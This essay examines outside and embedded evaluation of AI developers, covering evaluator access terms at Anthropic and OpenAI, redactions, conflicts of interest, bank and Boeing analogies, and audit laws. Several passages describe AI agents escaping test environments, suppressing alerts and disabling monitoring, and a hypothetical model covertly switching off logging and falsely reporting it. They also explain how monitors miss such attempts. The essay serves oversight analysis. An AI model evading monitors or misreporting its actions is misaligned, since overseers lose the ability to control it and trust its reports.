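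People could have checked one in twenty of the 1,562 transcripts that passed, or 78 in all. If 5 per cent of the transcripts that passed contained unnoticed cheating, the chance of finding none in the sample would be only about 2 per cent. The transcripts are very long, so suppose each takes four hours to read. At the $150 an hour that the study paid its human researchers, the check would cost about $47,000. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so ten full runs with five agents would cost no more than $9,600, not counting the hardware used for training. The check would cost almost five times as much as the agents did, so a developer will be tempted to have a model do it too.

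## Bringing in outside evaluators

A developer that won't pay people $47,000 to check its models' transcripts could let outsiders read them at the outsiders' own expense. OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before launch since GPT-4, but those testers saw little of the company beyond the model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some or all of what its staff can see.

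### What changes when the observer works for someone else

An evaluator whom the developer neither pays nor promotes can report, without losing her job, that October's alarms fell because someone widened the coding model's permissions. OpenAI's three dismissed safety researchers lacked that protection. The evaluator also gains nothing if the model ships on 2 November. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, described the temptation for insiders. Without hard constraints, he said, people in a race can easily persuade themselves that they need to cut the testing a little short.

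METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far of what this freedom can produce. METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

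METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development. An Anthropic employee may well have thought the same, but the public would probably not have read about it weeks before the company's stock-market listing.

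Outsiders still depend on the developer for information. An evaluator who doesn't know that anyone changed the coding model's permissions has no reason to ask for the record of the change, and a developer can answer every question honestly without mentioning it. Conversations with staff are therefore important. At Anthropic, METR could draw on interviews and informal polls on Slack, in which users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the figure is weak evidence of the speed-up, but an outsider limited to official documents would not have had it.

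Even unpaid evaluators can depend on the developer to invite them back. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model use (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the effect of this dependence unusually openly. METR offered the companies in that pilot a "silent exit option", contested relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful newspaper might drop such claims too, but METR also needs the companies' permission to carry out its next assessment.

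Using outside evaluators does not by itself make a test harder for a model to recognise. If the coding model can tell that an inbox with two employees and a payroll password is artificial, it can do so whether the developer or METR built the inbox. Embedded evaluators have an advantage here because they can read records of ordinary work, where the model had less reason to suspect a test.

Outside evaluators can rely on the same methods as the developers they assess. METR and Redwood Research used AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts, much as OpenAI uses AI to read its logs. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses the remark to question how complete the study was.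 METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot in its methods could affect both.

The small number of evaluators is a further limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people who also have to design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He expects that they will find real problems where they look, and that readers will mistake this for assurance about what they did not examine.

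### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Third-tier evaluators also get access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR is in the third tier and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first. The table also draws on The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

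| At Anthropic | METR | SecureBio | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 6 people | – | – |
| Duration | – | One review, after which Anthropic may widen its role | Investment planned over five years |
| Scope | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment and safeguards |
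| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow | "Comparable to an employee's" in the September plan; more limited than METR's in October |
| Funding | METR's own | – | Anthropic pays directly |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Only with approval | More limited than METR's |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Anthropic approves the report | – |
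| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | – | Direct conversations, under the September plan |

OpenAI negotiated a separate agreement with each of its four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, as quoted by Mowshowitz and ITPro, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more terms of Apollo's agreement.

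| At OpenAI | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 6 people | – | Staff whom OpenAI approves | – |
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Scope | Four claims about whether models subvert their safeguards | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, then a test of its monitors | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
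| Access | Code, data, training results and checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), for agreed claims, models and periods | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, old transcripts and safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Funding | – | Takes no payment | Takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | – |
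| Right to publish | Two reports | – | Yes, but nothing about models used only internally | Will publish findings as the work proceeds |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | – | OpenAI may request it for non-public information | – |
| Talking to staff | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | – |

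Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is unusual for a company to choose an assessor it has tried to buy.

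Transluce's agreement lets it take a dispute to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full report without redactions. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't give that route to dissenting members of the company's own Safety Advisory Group, so for six weeks Transluce's evaluators will have a clearer path to the directors than the staff who advise on releases.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest how much such a rule can hide, because unreleased models were behind much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old pace. He points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

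### What the evaluators may publish

Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quotes unnamed people as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks. Anthropic replied that the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, and that it reserved approval for new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

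Both companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one of them, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR has six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest its researchers refer to an unreleased model only by a codename (METR, February 2026). METR's team at Anthropic is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This rule protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also stops those colleagues from pointing out mistakes.

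The information readers need to judge the danger may also be what a rival would most like to have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, so readers cannot check its report that it saw no evidence of significant ones.

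Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help other developers go faster. The second reason is a real safety argument, but it also suits the company, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell how much of the redacted text it covers. McCandlish also described this assessment as separate from the embedded programme, so METR's current terms may or may not produce a fuller report.

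A developer can also control when a report appears. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. A pause of a few weeks makes sense if the report describes a flaw that attackers could exploit. There is less reason to delay a finding that the company ignored its own rules, since attackers cannot use it.

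### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI offered

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The terms OpenAI announced on 16 November fall short of that, and Transluce, which accepted them, says so in its announcement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation continues.

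That rule would be a serious obstacle in the permissions case. The engineer who knows that the on-call staff sign for everyone is unlikely to be among the researchers OpenAI selects to explain its training methods. If she approaches the assessors herself, her employer will learn of it, and she has just seen the company dismiss three safety researchers.

OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's role is narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR recommended that evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI will instead let METR examine one training run, though METR can set its own priorities within it.

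OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila explained the company's approach by saying that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to OpenAI, assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors would have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

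Starting with a pilot is sensible, particularly for a company whose agents had recently escaped its test environments. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap, because Anthropic had given METR access like an employee's a month earlier without a standard. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but thinks the pledge remains unmet. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027. The list of employees Transluce may talk to then will be a good test of whether the access is growing.

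### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Of Anthropic's three evaluators, Accenture has the weakest claim to independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. If Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of some $70 billion. Accenture could easily do without that money, but Faculty, which had a few hundred staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026, might find it harder.

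The companies' other business with each other is probably a stronger reason for tact. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt AI systems, including Claude. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe in a client's office, Accenture's consultants would have to explain why they had installed it.

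On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that embedded evaluators should have no significant other business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on what they find. Accenture fails the first condition, but nothing in the announcements suggests that its payment depends on its findings.

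Financial auditors had the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit. The law removed only part of the conflict, because the audited company still pays for the audit.

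Anthropic has reasons to choose Accenture, which knows how businesses use AI and can hire far more people than a nonprofit that relies on donations. The partnership is not exclusive, and in the long run Anthropic wants funding for outside evaluation to come from pooled or government sources. METR's critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Until pooled funding exists, Anthropic could use Accenture for labour-intensive red-teaming, have METR check a sample of the results, and leave the overall judgement to people with no commercial interest in the outcome.

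### One claim worked through

Apollo will start from specific claims, as in a safety case, rather than a general search for problems. It has agreed four claims with OpenAI, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This claim is the simplest to state and perhaps the hardest to support, because it says that something never happened. Suppose the assessors examine the hypothetical developer, whose models complete a million runs a week, or about 17 million over four months.

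The assessors first have to decide what counts as subversion. If the coding model switches off a logging program because the program slows a task, and reports doing so, that is careless but not covert. If it switches the program off and writes in its summary that logging was never enabled, that looks like subversion. An attempt that an engineer ordered as part of a test wouldn't count. If the assessors settle these cases only after reading the logs, the developer can dispute every example.

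They could then read a random sample. Suppose they read 30,000 runs, would recognise an attempt half the time, and find none. With *n* runs and detection rate *d*, the earlier rule of three becomes:

95% upper bound on the rate of attempts ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*) = 3 / (30,000 × 0.5) = 1 in 5,000

The 17 million runs could still include up to 3,400 attempts. The sample would rule out frequent attempts but provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

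The better evidence comes from monitors that read every run. If a monitor detects a share *d* of attempts and *k* attempts occurred, the chance that it missed them all is (1 − *d*)ᵏ. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, it would miss both of two attempts 4 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, it would miss all of 28 attempts about 5 per cent of the time. Copies of one model may also try the same trick, and a monitor that misses one such attempt will probably miss the others.

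The claim therefore depends on another of the four, that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. To support it, Apollo would want a list of every place the models ran, logs that no model could change, and a detection rate measured on planted cases. It would also want a written explanation of each serious flag and interviews with the staff who work beside the models.

One confirmed attempt would refute the claim for that model and period. OpenAI has disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If any of them did so covertly and on their own initiative, the claim is false for that model. But Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods. It could find the claim true of the models it examined in spring 2027 even if there had been an incident the previous autumn, and someone who reads only the headline would not notice the difference.

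A redaction could hide the facts readers need to judge how strong a report's conclusion is. For example, a report might read "we found no attempts in [redacted] runs". With perfect detection and a random sample, 3,000 runs would put the upper bound on the rate of attempts at 1 in 1,000, and 3 million would put it at 1 in a million. OpenAI might have a good reason to conceal the number, since it would reveal how heavily the company uses its models. Redacting the description of one ambiguous incident would do more harm, because readers could not judge whether the agent was subverting a monitor or clearing up a faulty one.

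Apollo has a valuable right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Information from conversations with employees is harder to use, because Apollo may not publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer remembers an agent disabling a monitor, and the agent also deleted the log, Apollo may have no independent evidence of what happened. If OpenAI then declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions.

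Stating the claims in advance follows Landau's advice, but it means nobody is assigned to look for dangers outside the four claims. METR's assessment of one training run looks for some of those dangers, since its purpose includes finding failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

### Bank examiners and Boeing's representatives

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners, dismiss them or refuse to show them its records. But the examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so the public learns little unless the regulator takes formal action. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings but has no legal right to any information from the developer.

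JPMorgan Chase's losses of 2012 show that even examiners with legal powers can miss serious problems. The New York Times reported that year that about 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank, though none in the offices of the unit that made the losing trades. Senate investigators found that JPMorgan had left important data about those trades out of its reports to its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. They also criticised the regulator for failing to notice when some monthly reports stopped arriving and for not investigating repeated breaches of the unit's risk limits. Six invited evaluators with a publishing agreement could miss similar problems, since they are far fewer and have no legal powers.

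Evaluators who stay at a lab for a long time may also become too deferential to it. A 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found its examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. US law makes some senior examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they have examined. The protocols in OpenAI's announcement also include a section on cooling-off periods. AI evaluators may need them more than bank examiners do, because labs recruit from the same small group of specialists that evaluators come from.

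At Boeing, by contrast, the company's own employees acted for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of its certification work to manufacturers' engineers. These engineers previously reported directly to the FAA, but from 2009 Boeing managed its own. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people.

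Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The final report of the House of Representatives' transport committee (2020) found that the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing employees created inherent conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of these representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2013, one representative had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have brought more scrutiny. Boeing also withheld from the FAA a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and judged the result catastrophic.

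The Transportation Department's inspector general found that during flight testing Boeing let MCAS move the horizontal tail about four times as far as first planned, but sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. AI developers could easily repeat this failure, for example by widening the coding model's permissions in September without telling the evaluator who approved them in August.

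A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and had contributed to aviation's safety record, though other inquiries faulted it. Few regulators could afford to employ enough specialists to check every part of an aircraft or a frontier model. Congress kept delegation but, in a law of December 2020, gave the FAA a say in who represents it and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those representatives' work.

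Boeing's representatives understood the aircraft, and JPMorgan's examiners had independence and legal powers. An embedded evaluator needs technical understanding, independence and legal powers, but in autumn 2026 none has the legal powers. Among the other requirements, the easiest step for a developer is to give up control over who does the work and whom they may talk to, but OpenAI kept a say in both.

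### Audits that the law requires

Illinois will require external audits of frontier developers from 2028. At the current pace, a developer will probably release three or four more major models before then.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required annual third-party audits from 2026. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which he signed a year later, requires less. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks. A company that used none could comply by saying so, though the disclosure might embarrass it.

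In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception may apply often while so few groups can do the work.

The outside auditor in the White House Accord is only a promise. The arrangements in the two tables above are also voluntary, including METR's desks at Anthropic and Transluce's access to OpenAI's directors. No law described here requires a developer to let evaluators work on its premises, read its internal messages or speak privately to its engineers. A company that disliked the evaluators' first report could decline to arrange a second.
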